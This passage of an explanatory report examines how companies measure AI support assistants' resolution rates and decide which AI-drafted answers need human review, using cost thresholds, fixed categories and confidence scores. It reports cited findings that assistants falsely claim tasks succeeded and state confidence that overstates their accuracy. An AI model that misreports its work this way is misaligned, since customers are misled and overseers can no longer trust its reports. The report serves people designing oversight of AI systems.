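| Refund details and an invitation to reply | 55 | 20 | 25 | 75% | 73% |

If the shop automatically sends any type of answer with a recorded success rate of at least 85%, the claims form goes out without review, even though people give up after receiving it, and the better answer waits for a reviewer.

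Collecting more tickets wouldn't help, because the errors in the records all favour answers that discourage a reply. Random errors would instead make good and bad answers harder to tell apart. A confidence score fitted to such records could even appear well calibrated, with 90% of the answers scored 0.9 ending without a complaint. It would predict complaints accurately but still be a poor guide to whether the answers were correct.

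The same bias can enter the assistant itself. Fin's developers write that their models for finding relevant documents will "learn from successful conversations" and that every resolved interaction will be a chance to improve. If this includes assumed resolutions, the models could learn to select passages that end conversations over passages that solve problems. There is some evidence that the developers take the difference between assumed and confirmed resolutions seriously, since they report the improvement from their newer answer model, Apex 2.0, as an 8.6% increase in Fin's confirmed resolutions, a more demanding measure than total resolutions.

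Ignoring the silent tickets still leaves the success rate biased. In the example with 1,000 tickets, it would leave 300 confirmations and 200 escalations, which gives a success rate of 60% when the true rate is 65%. Customers who write "thanks" or demand a person are not typical of the rest. A safer approach is to record silent tickets as unknown and find out how some of them turned out.

### Better ways to find out

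When the assistant says it has taken an action, the company can check its own records. If the assistant tells a customer that it has issued a refund, a program can look for the payment and reopen the ticket if there isn't one. One participant in evidueMaker's thread recommends this check for Fin, using the payment system or billing database. It doesn't require judging the customer's mood, and it works on every ticket.

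Advani's results suggest that such a check could matter a great deal. False claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecommunications, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani cautions that telecommunications is a single domain and that other differences could explain the gap. A database check will still accept a refund that went through but broke the shop's policy. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that a related benchmark had counted as successes.

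Many answers involve no action, and for those the most useful signal that is easy to collect is recontact, when the customer returns with the same problem. Fin now reports the share of conversations in which a customer starts a new conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a resolution. Intercom marked Osmundsen's request for such a measure as released in June 2026. The figure includes customers who return about something unrelated. It is also a share of all conversations, not just resolved ones, so it can be low simply because the AI resolved few of them.

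A company that wants to include phone calls and emails has to combine the records itself. A participant in the same thread describes exporting the AI's resolved conversations and the contacts from every other channel, then matching them by customer, since a conversation number won't carry over from chat to phone. The company flags anyone who returned within 72 hours, and again within seven days, then reads a sample to separate old problems from new ones. For the late parcel, even seven days could be too short if the bank takes ten days to show a refund, so the shop should choose the period based on when the customer would notice the failure.

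An AI assistant's recontact rate is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. After 43% of them, the customer made contact again about the same issue within seven days. The AI handled fewer than 2% of these chats, so the figure mainly reflects human service. A company that found the same rate for its assistant might conclude that the AI was failing badly, even if its employees did no better.

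The study also included a randomized experiment in which some workers supervised an AI on standard requests and others answered everything themselves. With the AI, customers' ratings on those requests were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Recontact was 2.3 percentage points higher, but the uncertainty ranged from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. The increase was statistically significant when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the view that the AI solved as many problems as people did.

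Ratings and recontact differed most clearly in chats that the AI completed alone. Customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower than similar chats with people, but contacted support again at about the same rate. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI's communication style. That is plausible, but the pattern would be the same if customers disliked the answer and gave up. We can't tell which explanation is right from the ratings alone, since customers rated only 17% of chats.

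Follow-up questions give an earlier warning than recontact. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study of people using chatbots for everyday tasks such as coding and writing, users reported failure in 30% of conversations in which they sent a follow-up and in 12% of those with a single message. A support team could look first at tickets where the customer sent a follow-up. But relying on this signal would miss failures like those in the 12%, where the user hit a problem and wrote nothing more. One participant said after a long coding session that it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting".

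A company can learn about customers who leave no signal by having people grade a random sample of silent tickets. The graders need the policy and the order record as well as the conversation. They shouldn't know that the customer went quiet, since they might take the silence as a sign of success. They can check whether an answer was correct and whether the refund went out, but for some problems, such as a coffee machine that won't start, somebody has to ask the customer whether the fix worked.

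The sample doesn't have to be large. If assessors look at 200 of the 500 silent tickets in the invented example and find 60 unsolved, they can estimate that 30% of all the silent tickets are unsolved, with a margin of about six percentage points. The true resolution rate is then probably between 62% and 68%, well below the 80% on the dashboard.

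## How does the cost of a mistake decide when review is worth it?

A shop may find in an audit that 5% of its unreviewed answers are wrong. That rate is probably acceptable for delivery estimates, but it isn't for questions about whether a heater with a damaged cable is safe to use. To decide which answers to review, the shop has to compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of having a person look for it.

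### The break-even point

Suppose an answer is correct with probability *p*, a wrong answer causes a loss of *E* dollars, and a review costs *R* dollars. Assume for now that the reviewer catches every error. If the shop sends the answer without review, it loses *E* whenever the answer is wrong, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*E*. If a person reviews the draft, the shop pays *R* every time and loses nothing more. Sending without review is cheaper only when

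(1 − *p*)*E* < *R*.

Dividing by *E* and rearranging gives

*p* > 1 − *R*/*E*.

The right-hand side is the threshold for the gate, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. In the invented examples below, a review costs $4, which is six minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour.

| Wrong answer | Cost of the mistake | Threshold | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong delivery day | $10 | 0.60 | 4 in 10 |
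| Refuses a refund the customer is owed | $80 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| Gives an impostor access to an account | $2,000 | 0.998 | 1 in 500 |

If each answer has a 97% chance of being correct, the expected loss is $0.30 for the delivery question, $2.40 for the refund and $60 for the account. The shop should send the first two without review and review the third, even though the AI is equally reliable on all three.

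*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based approach to Chow, who proposed it in 1970 for pattern recognition, where a program sorts inputs into classes and can decline to classify the doubtful ones. Under Chow's rule, the program should decline when the expected loss from classifying is at least the cost of declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need the exact probability that an answer is correct, only whether it is above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the program should answer whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

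DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove two theorems about this rule for an AI system that estimates its own chance of being right. According to Theorem 1, if the estimates are accurate, exactly one threshold minimises the expected cost, and it is the one derived above. A lower threshold lets through answers whose expected loss is greater than the cost of a review, and a higher one pays for reviews that cost more than they save. (This requires some answers to have probabilities near the threshold. Otherwise a small change makes no difference.)

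If a system's estimates are all too high or all too low by the same amount, a larger error means a higher expected cost (Theorem 2). A system that overstates every probability by 0.05 will send, without review, a refund answer that has only a 0.90 probability of being correct. The expected loss is $8, twice the price of a review. If the system understates every probability by 0.05, it sends every refund answer to a reviewer. For the $2,000 mistake, overstating by 0.01 lets through answers with an expected loss of $24. Estimates therefore need to be much more accurate when mistakes are expensive, and whether AI systems can provide such estimates is a separate, difficult question.

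An assistant that decides for itself when to escalate also has a threshold, even if nobody chose it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models prediction tasks, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and told them how accurate the prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate at an accuracy of 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. With a $4 review, those thresholds would suit mistakes costing about $8.50 and $44. Telling another model, Qwen3.5-9B, that an error cost four times as much as escalating raised its rate of correct choices only from 62% to 64%. The rate reached 79% when the model also reasoned at length first. Newer models may do better, and the researchers got nearly perfect decisions by training Qwen on worked cost calculations. Still, a shop shouldn't assume that its assistant escalates when the shop's own costs justify it.

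*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also reports that as the penalty for wrong answers rose, models' average scores on two very hard benchmarks fell below zero. The models could have scored zero by declining every question.

In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) tested the rule on a public set of 47,837 IT help desk requests, which the software only had to sort into categories. Gupta assumed that sorting a ticket by hand costs 1 unit and a wrong choice costs 5, which gives a threshold of 0.80. A simple classifier trained on past tickets cost 38% less when it passed low-confidence tickets to a person than when it sorted every ticket itself, and wrong choices fell from 15.3% to 3.5%. The best cut-off for its raw confidence scores was 0.60, presumably because the scores understated its accuracy.

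Language models did much worse in the same test. After Gupta corrected their overconfident scores, seven of the eight set-ups had no ticket above 0.80, so a person would have had to sort every ticket. The models were small and had no definitions of the categories, so this is weak evidence about current assistants. But the test does show that a gate can't make a weak system useful, because it sends nearly all the work back to people.

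### When the reviewer misses mistakes

Some work on review thresholds, such as *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), deliberately assumes perfect reviewers to keep the analysis simple. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches only a share *d* of the wrong drafts. A reviewed answer then costs *R* plus the expected loss from the errors that get through, which is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*E*. Sending without review is cheaper when

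(1 − *p*)*E* < *R* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*E*,

which simplifies to

*p* > 1 − *R*/(*dE*).

If the reviewer catches half the errors, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90 for the refund and from 0.998 to 0.996 for the account.

Consider a refund answer with a 0.92 chance of being correct. A perfect review costs $4 and prevents an expected loss of $6.40, so it is worthwhile. A reviewer who catches half the errors still costs $4 but prevents only $3.20, so the shop does better to send the answer without review. Its lowest possible cost then rises from $4 to $6.40. The confidence threshold for skipping review has fallen because reviewers catch fewer errors, not because the tickets are safer, and the AI is still wrong 8% of the time. Before giving up on review, the shop could try to raise *d*, the share of errors reviewers catch, for example by showing them the policy and the order record next to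 each draft. The shop has to measure *d* in practice.

With the same reviewer, the threshold for the $10 delivery question falls to 0.20, so the shop would send even answers that are wrong four times out of five. At that threshold, sending and reviewing both cost $8 per ticket, but the formula compares only these two options. If an employee can write a correct answer from scratch for $6, the shop should stop using the AI for such questions.

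Reviewers can also turn a correct draft into a wrong one. Lonkar (2026) allows for this in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a study of software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar assumes that a fixed share of items is still wrong after review, however accurate the AI was. If that share is 1%, the threshold for the $2,000 mistake falls from 0.998 to 0.988. At that rate, once the AI is right more than 99% of the time, review would add more errors than it removed, even if it cost nothing.

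### The cost of waiting

Review also makes the customer wait. If the wait does *D* dollars of harm, the threshold becomes 1 − (*R* + *D*)/(*dE*). With a perfect reviewer and a wait that does $2 of harm, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.925 for the refund but only from 0.998 to 0.997 for the account. Ordinary delays therefore hardly affect the decision when mistakes are very expensive.

Some delays are much worse. A traveller whose card stops working abroad may need help within minutes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software security, notes that prior approval isn't possible when a decision must be made faster than a competent person can review it. The company then has to either automate the decision in some form without prior approval or not automate it.

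Every review also delays the other tickets. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI drafts while more work arrives. Other things being equal, the average wait is proportional to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of the team's capacity in use. The wait is therefore nearly five times as long when the team is 95% busy as when it is 80% busy. If a busy team starts reviewing delivery estimates, a customer with a hijacked account waits longer too.

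In their model, checking a draft is worthwhile when its risk of error exceeds the cost of reviewer time divided by the product of the reviewer's skill and the loss from an error. This threshold closely resembles *R*/(*dE*), except that the cost of time rises as the queue grows. A team that minimises its costs therefore checks less when it is busy. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and lengthen the queue, which raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. The team would then send drafts with a 30% chance of error without review. This result is theoretical but plausible for support, because the weeks before Christmas bring both more tickets and more unusual problems.

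When reviewers can't read every draft that falls below the threshold, they can use the same quantities to decide which to read first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, multiply the risk of error by its severity and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then divide by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review a fifth. Ranking by risk alone gave reviewers about 43 errors that they could correct from the available evidence, and the new ranking gave them 102. But the new ranking left a larger number of serious errors unread, because some of the worst ones were hard to fix. A shop that ranked its tickets this way would need a separate rule to send questions about allergies to review.

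### Why some tickets always need a person

As *E* grows, the required accuracy approaches 100%, and at some point a team can no longer show that its assistant is good enough.

Suppose reviewers check *n* answers of one kind and find no errors. If the true error rate were *η*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *η*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *η*, the team needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires about 3/*η* error-free answers. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 such answers.

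The team would need six correct answers in a row on the delivery question before it could stop reviewing, and 59 on the refund. It would need 1,497 on the account request, and one error would raise that to about 2,370. A shop with 20 account requests a month would take more than six years to collect 1,497 answers. For a mistake costing $50,000, the team would need about 37,400 correct answers, and reviewing them would cost $150,000. Even if the reviewer catches only half the errors, the decision doesn't change much, because the accuracy required to skip review is still 0.99984.

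Even these numbers are too low if the answers depend on one another. Lonkar warns against counting invoices based on one supplier's template as separate tests, and the same applies to hundreds of answers drawn from one help page. A new model or a policy change also makes earlier results less relevant.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of how long workers should spend checking AI drafts. If a worker needs five minutes on average to find an error and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking stops being worthwhile only when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To show that its error rate is that low, a company has to check 352 drafts without finding an error before it can justify stopping.

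For the most expensive mistakes, the formula therefore leads to a fixed rule that a person reviews every ticket, whatever its confidence score. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives another reason for such rules. If a harm is irreversible and larger than the firm is willing to bear, the firm has to prevent the error rather than find it later, either by denying the AI permission to take the action or by requiring a separate approval process.

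### What makes a mistake reversible?

A mistake usually costs less if the company can undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an AI system's action. The system must have a complete record of the previous state, whoever is responsible must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change.

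Suppose an assistant changes a delivery address by mistake. If an employee notices within ten minutes, they can restore the old address from the record. Once the courier has left the parcel at the wrong house, correcting the record doesn't bring the parcel back. Restoring old data can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made since.

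Waghmare and Sufi class any message meant for an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. By that standard every support answer is irreversible, including one that gives the shop's opening hours. Reversibility alone therefore can't decide whether review is worth it, and Waghmare and Sufi don't treat it as a substitute for severity. *E* depends on whether the shop can correct the answer before the customer acts on it.

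*Builder, Defender, Breaker* nevertheless ranks reversibility as the most important criterion, because it "converts an error into a cost". A shop can estimate what it costs to cancel a duplicate order, but it can't estimate *E* in the same way for deleting a customer's only copy of their family photos. Human approval makes a mistake less likely, but *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it doesn't make an action reversible, because that depends on the action and not on who authorised it.

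### Which tickets belong in the fixed categories?

Review is most clearly worth it for irreversible actions with serious consequences, such as deleting an account and its data, or cancelling a booking that the customer can't get back at the same price. Even reversing a decision may not undo its effects. For example, a cybersecurity firm found most of its data missing after Anthropic restored its account.

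Payments above a limit set by the formula also belong here. If a wrong refund costs the shop its full amount, review is worthwhile for any refund larger than *R*/(*d*(1 − *p*)), which is $200 with a perfect reviewer and an assistant that is right 98% of the time. The shop should apply the limit to each customer's total over a period, since people who learn about it may split one claim into several. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns* summarises OpenAI's advice to rate each tool by its reversibility, level of access and financial impact, and to pause before actions such as a large refund.

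Granting account access can be more dangerous than making a payment because it allows further actions. An impostor who changes the email address on an account can then reset the password, order goods and lock out the owner. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classes changes to permissions as both irreversible and likely to increase other risks. Past accuracy is also a poor guide here because attackers look for requests that the assistant handles badly.

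When a mistake endangers someone's health or safety, compensation may not repair the harm. If a customer asks whether a biscuit contains nuts and the product page is out of date, there is no sensible limit to the harm a wrong answer could cause. Waiting can also be dangerous, so the shop could immediately send a message that a person has approved in advance, such as an instruction not to eat the product, while an employee checks the ingredients.

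Wrong answers about legal rights can cause a loss that appears only later. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that their warranty has expired, the customer may throw away the receipt or miss the deadline for a claim. Moffatt relied on a wrong answer about when to apply for a discount and needed 15 months to recover the money. In some cases, laws and contracts also require human involvement regardless of the formula's result.

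A customer's signs of distress are a reason to hand over the whole conversation early. In the Alibaba experiment, Wang and colleagues compared chats that the AI passed to a worker with similar chats that people handled from the start. When the software escalated because a request was too difficult for the AI, the chat took 19% longer but ended about as well. When it escalated because the customer was frustrated, the chat took 41% longer, customers were six percentage points more likely to contact support again, and ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale. These handovers tended to come late in the chat, and the workers then wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Chats that workers took over on their own initiative, usually earlier, went better. The researchers didn't randomise the timing, so differences between customers may explain some of the gap.

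Software may also miss distress. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested an assistant that directs such customers to the right team. Automated and human ratings agreed only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration, compared with 76 to 92% on more objective criteria. A request for a person, or a mention of bereavement or debt, is a more reliable trigger for human review than an estimate of the customer's mood.

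Questions that the company's documents don't answer belong on the list for a different reason. A mistake may do little harm, but the assistant has nothing to base a correct answer on, so *p* is low or unknown, as with the invented login policy at Cursor. The vendor My AskAI's *When Should AI Escalate to a Human?* (2026) treats this as a separate test from the stakes of the question. It reports that the vendor's client Edel Optics raised the share of tickets the AI resolved from 25% to 79% by giving it access to order and delivery data. My AskAI counts any ticket that didn't go to a person as resolved, so the improvement in correct answers may be smaller. Still, the example shows that tickets can leave this category once the company supplies the missing information, which isn't true of a question about allergies.

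### Answers that are cheap to correct

At the other extreme, some mistakes cost less than a review. If the assistant asks for an order number that the customer has already given, the customer loses perhaps a minute. With *E* at $1 and *R* at $4, the threshold is below zero, so review would not be worth paying for at any level of accuracy.

A mistake does little harm when the customer notices it soon, hasn't yet done anything costly because of it, and can easily get the right answer. A wrong delivery day usually meets these conditions, because the customer notices when the parcel doesn't come, but not if the customer took an unpaid day off work to receive it. A wrongly refused refund looks just as harmless in the ticket, but the customer may never learn that the refusal was wrong.

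Even within one topic, some mistakes are easier to correct than others. An assistant that gives a customer the wrong steps for requesting a refund can usually correct them in its next message, but a customer who is wrongly told that they don't qualify may give up without replying.

### Where the formula can mislead

The most serious problem is deciding whose losses to include in *E*. Suppose a shop wrongly refuses ten refunds of $80. Nine customers accept the refusal. The tenth complains, gets the money and takes up $30 of staff time. The shop has kept $720 that it owed and spent $30, so it gains an average of $69 per mistake. If *E* includes only the shop's own costs, it is negative, and review is never worth it under the formula.

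A company can make this error in good faith. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, estimates the cost of a mistake from the business a company loses when errors drive customers away. This is a reasonable measure of the company's loss, but a customer who believes a wrong refusal may stay, and then the estimate counts no loss. To decide whether an answer is safe for customers, the shop should include the customer's $80 in *E*, whether or not they complain.

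An average can also hide rare, expensive mistakes. Suppose one mistake in 1,000 costs $100,000 and the rest cost $10 each. The average is about $110, which gives a threshold of 0.96. A team that looks at 200 past mistakes has an 82% chance of seeing only $10 ones, in which case it would estimate the cost at $10 and set the threshold at 0.60. Even with the correct average, one loss of $100,000 counts the same in expected cost as 10,000 losses of $10, although a small shop might survive only the small losses.

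The formula also treats each ticket separately, but AI errors often repeat. If 95% of answers are correct, the errors may be scattered at random, or the assistant may be wrong every time on a topic that makes up 5% of tickets. At $10 each, the 840 wrong answers from the outdated return page would cost $8,400. The first review that exposes such an error is worth far more than the formula's estimate if someone then fixes the cause.

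Often nobody has estimated the costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes this as usual in practice, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list their assumption of known, fixed costs as a limitation. A rough lower bound can still help. Gupta cites an average cost of $17.19 for an IT help-desk ticket handled by phone in North America. If each wrong answer leads to one such call and no other harm, the threshold is already 0.77.

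Lijo suggests calculating the cost of a mistake at which the decision would change. For example, if an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Similarly, if an assistant is right 95% of the time and a $4 review would catch every mistake, review is worth it only where a mistake costs more than $80. A support manager who can't put a price on a wrong warranty answer can probably still say whether it would cost more than $80.

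When the manager can't tell whether review is worth it, review is the safer choice. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes the AI makes a tenth of its actual errors loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost to missed errors, while one who believes it makes ten times its actual errors loses about seven minutes. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that a worker can always find more errors by checking longer.

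### Are fixed categories too blunt?

Fixed categories can waste a lot of effort. If every billing question goes to a person, someone has to review even a request for a copy of an invoice. Customers wait longer, and reviewers get used to approving drafts without reading them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes this "approval fatigue" and notes that broad categories block safe actions, while very narrow ones are hard to maintain.

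Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that researchers at Anthropic object to rules that prescribe a particular form of oversight for AI agents that write software, such as human approval of every action. In their data, experienced users let the agent work without approving each step more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Being ready to intervene may therefore work better than approving every action.

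This is a good argument against reviewing every ticket, but it applies less well to expensive mistakes in support. A programmer can watch the agent and stop it halfway, whereas a customer may read an answer and act on it before any employee sees it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that only a tiny fraction of the agents' actions were irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is sending messages to people outside the organisation, which a support assistant does routinely.

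Deciding what belongs in a category also takes judgement. A member of Waghmare and Sufi's own team, with AI help, rated 148 software tools for reversibility. The ratings matched the project's draft labels for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67. A company that always chooses the stricter label will soon have more reviews than its staff can do properly.

However, a single confidence threshold for all tickets would be cruder than fixed categories, because it requires the same confidence whether a mistake would mean a wrong delivery day or a hijacked account. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) argues for separate thresholds for different classes when a system's probability estimates contain errors. Fixed categories go further by ignoring the confidence score where even a small error in it would do too much harm. Many are also easy to enforce. For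 example, ordinary software can check whether a refund exceeds $200 without judging whether the answer is right.

The categories work better if the shop defines them by what could go wrong rather than by topic. Within billing, for example, it can let the assistant send copies of invoices automatically but have a person handle disputes about double charges. If reviewers then find no errors in 59 consecutive answers about a common $80 billing problem, the shop has some basis for letting the assistant send those answers without review too. A similar record would not justify skipping review for questions about nuts, because a wrong answer could cause an allergic reaction.

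## Can an AI system tell which of its answers are wrong?

To apply the cost rule, a shop needs to know how likely each answer is to be correct. A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has a probability given the text before it. But as Alves and Vermeersch point out, nothing the model computes while writing gives the probability that the whole answer is correct. The shop has to estimate that probability, and some methods work much better than others.

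### Five ways to score an answer

The simplest method averages the token probabilities. Software usually takes the geometric mean, so that a long answer doesn't score lower just because it is long. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 gets (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3), or about 0.69. This measures how predictable the wording is, and a false sentence can be very predictable. An answer that copies the wrong return period from an outdated help page may score close to 1. The method also can't always be used, because most of the leading models don't consistently provide token probabilities to their users (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*).

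A company can also ask the model to give a confidence score after each answer, for example from 0 to 100. This works with any model and costs almost nothing, but the score may not match the model's accuracy. Answers scored 95 might be right only 60% of the time. Asking for a score can also affect the answers. On one set of unfamiliar questions, Alves and Vermeersch's model answered 65.4% correctly without giving a score and 60.4% correctly when it had to give one.

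A second model can also judge the answer. It reads the question, the source text and the answer, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The judge can be the same model with new instructions or a model from another company. A different model is probably safer, but it may still make some of the same errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave the same 41 questions to leading models from six companies and found that they tended to fail on the same ones, although the size of the overlap depended heavily on how strictly the answers were graded.

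A fourth kind of score measures how often repeated answers agree. Suppose the software runs a customer's question five times, and four of the answers give a return period of 14 days while one gives 30. The score for "14 days" is then 0.8. This method is good at exposing guesses, because guesses tend to vary, but it can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Five runs also cost five times as much as one. If the assistant takes actions, the shop also needs a test copy of its systems so that the repeated runs don't issue real refunds.

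The last method is to train a classifier, a small program that learns from answers already graded as right or wrong. Some classifiers read only the text of the question, the source and the answer. Others read the model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. A company can use the internal state only if it runs the model on its own computers or its supplier exposes these numbers. Otherwise, it needs a classifier that reads only the text.

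### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an AI answers 100 tickets, gets 81 right, and a program scores every answer 0.81. The score is perfectly calibrated, because 81% of the answers scored 0.81 are correct, but it is useless as a gate. The shop sends all 100 answers, including the 19 wrong ones, if the threshold is 0.81 or lower, and none if it is higher.

Suppose another program gives each of the 81 correct answers a score of 0.4 and each of the 19 wrong ones a score of 0.3. These scores are very poor as probabilities, but the program discriminates perfectly, so a gate with a threshold of 0.35 would send every correct answer and hold back every wrong one.

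The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the constant score and 1 for the second program. To measure calibration, researchers often sort the answers into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of correct answers. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, and zero is best.

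Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. With a few hundred graded answers, a team can fit a curve that converts each raw score into the accuracy observed at that score. One common version, Platt scaling, is

*p*′ = σ(*a* · logit(*p*) + *b*),

where *p* is the raw score, logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1, and *a* and *b* come from the graded answers. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, this reduced the calibration error of their best classifier from 0.22 to 0.006. The curve leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it can't help if right and wrong answers have the same scores to begin with.

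*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after checks, its average stated chance was 62%, which was far too high, as it solved only nine (10%). The ratings were still of some use in deciding which problems to try first. Their AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved 24% of the problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 7% of the rest.

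### How much of the work can a gate take over?

Alves and Vermeersch (November 2026) compared several of these methods by how many answers can go out unreviewed if a given share of those answers has to be correct. They used Gemma 2, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It answered 10,705 test questions and got 81% right. Almost all the questions came from SQuAD, a public collection in which the answer is a phrase in a short passage supplied with the question.

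Their best scorer is a classifier that reads the model's internal state after the last word of the answer. It has only 2,305 adjustable numbers, and fitting it took less than two minutes once the team had run the model on about 88,000 training questions. They also trained three text-only classifiers for closed models. The "purpose-built judge" in the table is Laya, an open model designed to return a probability instead of text.

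| Score | AUROC | Calibration error | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Best text-only classifier at 95% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Purpose-built judge | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
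| Model's stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three scores with the lowest calibration error are the worst gates at a 95% target. The model's stated confidence took only eight values across 10,705 answers and stayed close to the average accuracy, much like the constant score of 0.81. With a threshold of 0.5, stated confidence let through 91% of the wrong answers. A manager who compared products by calibration error alone would have chosen one of these three scores.

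AUROC can also mislead, because methods with similar AUROCs can let a gate send very different shares of the answers. Token probabilities have an AUROC of 0.80 and the best classifier has 0.88, but at the 95% target, a gate using token probabilities sends 15.4% of the answers and one using the classifier sends 62.1%. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, whereas a strict gate sends only the top-ranked answers, so a few confident errors there can raise the threshold a lot.

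The token-probability score also depends on which words it covers. Its AUROC of 0.80 comes from the short answer alone. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over everything the model wrote, including a sentence of explanation and some formatting, the AUROC fell to 0.64. A support reply is mostly greeting, apology and explanation, so a company would have to find the part that contains the answer before computing the score.

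*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why a classifier does so much better than the model's own statement about the same answer. It reports that models' internal states contain a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that the models' stated confidence depends on a different and almost unrelated part of the internal state. A classifier can read the accuracy signal directly. Customers of closed models can't access the internal state, and their best option in the table covers 22.7%.

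### What 95% means for 10,000 tickets

If these results carried over to a shop with 10,000 tickets, the best gate would send 6,210 answers without review, and about 310 of them would be wrong. The other 3,790 would go to staff. About 43% of those drafts would be wrong, compared with 19% of all drafts, so reviewers would at least be checking the drafts more likely to contain errors. With the best text-only classifier, the shop would send 2,270 answers without review, about 115 of them wrong. It would send 50 if the model judged its own answers, and none if it relied on the model's stated confidence.

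The 95% is an average over all the answers the gate sends, and answers that only just pass are less accurate. The gate sends 3,820 answers at a 97% target and 6,210 at a 95% target. Comparing the number of correct answers at each target gives an estimate of the accuracy of the 2,390 answers that pass only at the lower target.

| Answers, from highest score to lowest | Number | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
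| Sent at a 97% target | 3,820 | 115 | 97% |
| Added when the target drops to 95% | 2,390 | 195 | 92% |
| Added when the target drops to 90% | 2,340 | 545 | 77% |
| The rest | 1,450 | 1,045 | 28% |

This matters because the cost rule applies to each answer and not to the average. For a wrongly refused refund that costs $80 and a review that costs $4, the rule requires every unreviewed answer to have at least a 95% chance of being correct. A shop that instead sets its gate so that sent answers are 95% correct on average will also send the second group in the table. The 195 errors in that group would cost $15,600, while reviewing the whole group would cost $9,560. (If reviewers catch only half of the errors, sending is cheaper after all.)

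Alves and Vermeersch chose each threshold on the same answers they used to measure it, which can make a gate look better than it is. To check for this, they also chose thresholds on nine tenths of the answers and tested them on the rest. The best classifier still covered 61.9% of the answers at 95% accuracy, but one text-only classifier with its threshold set for 97% accuracy reached only 94.2% on the held-back answers, nearly twice the intended error rate. None of these thresholds comes with a statistical guarantee.

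### Unfamiliar questions

A shop's tickets change whenever it launches a product or rewrites a policy, so it matters how well a gate handles questions unlike those it was trained on. Alves and Vermeersch tested this, without retraining anything, on 8,724 questions from six other public collections, including ones based on biomedical research, film plots and school textbooks.

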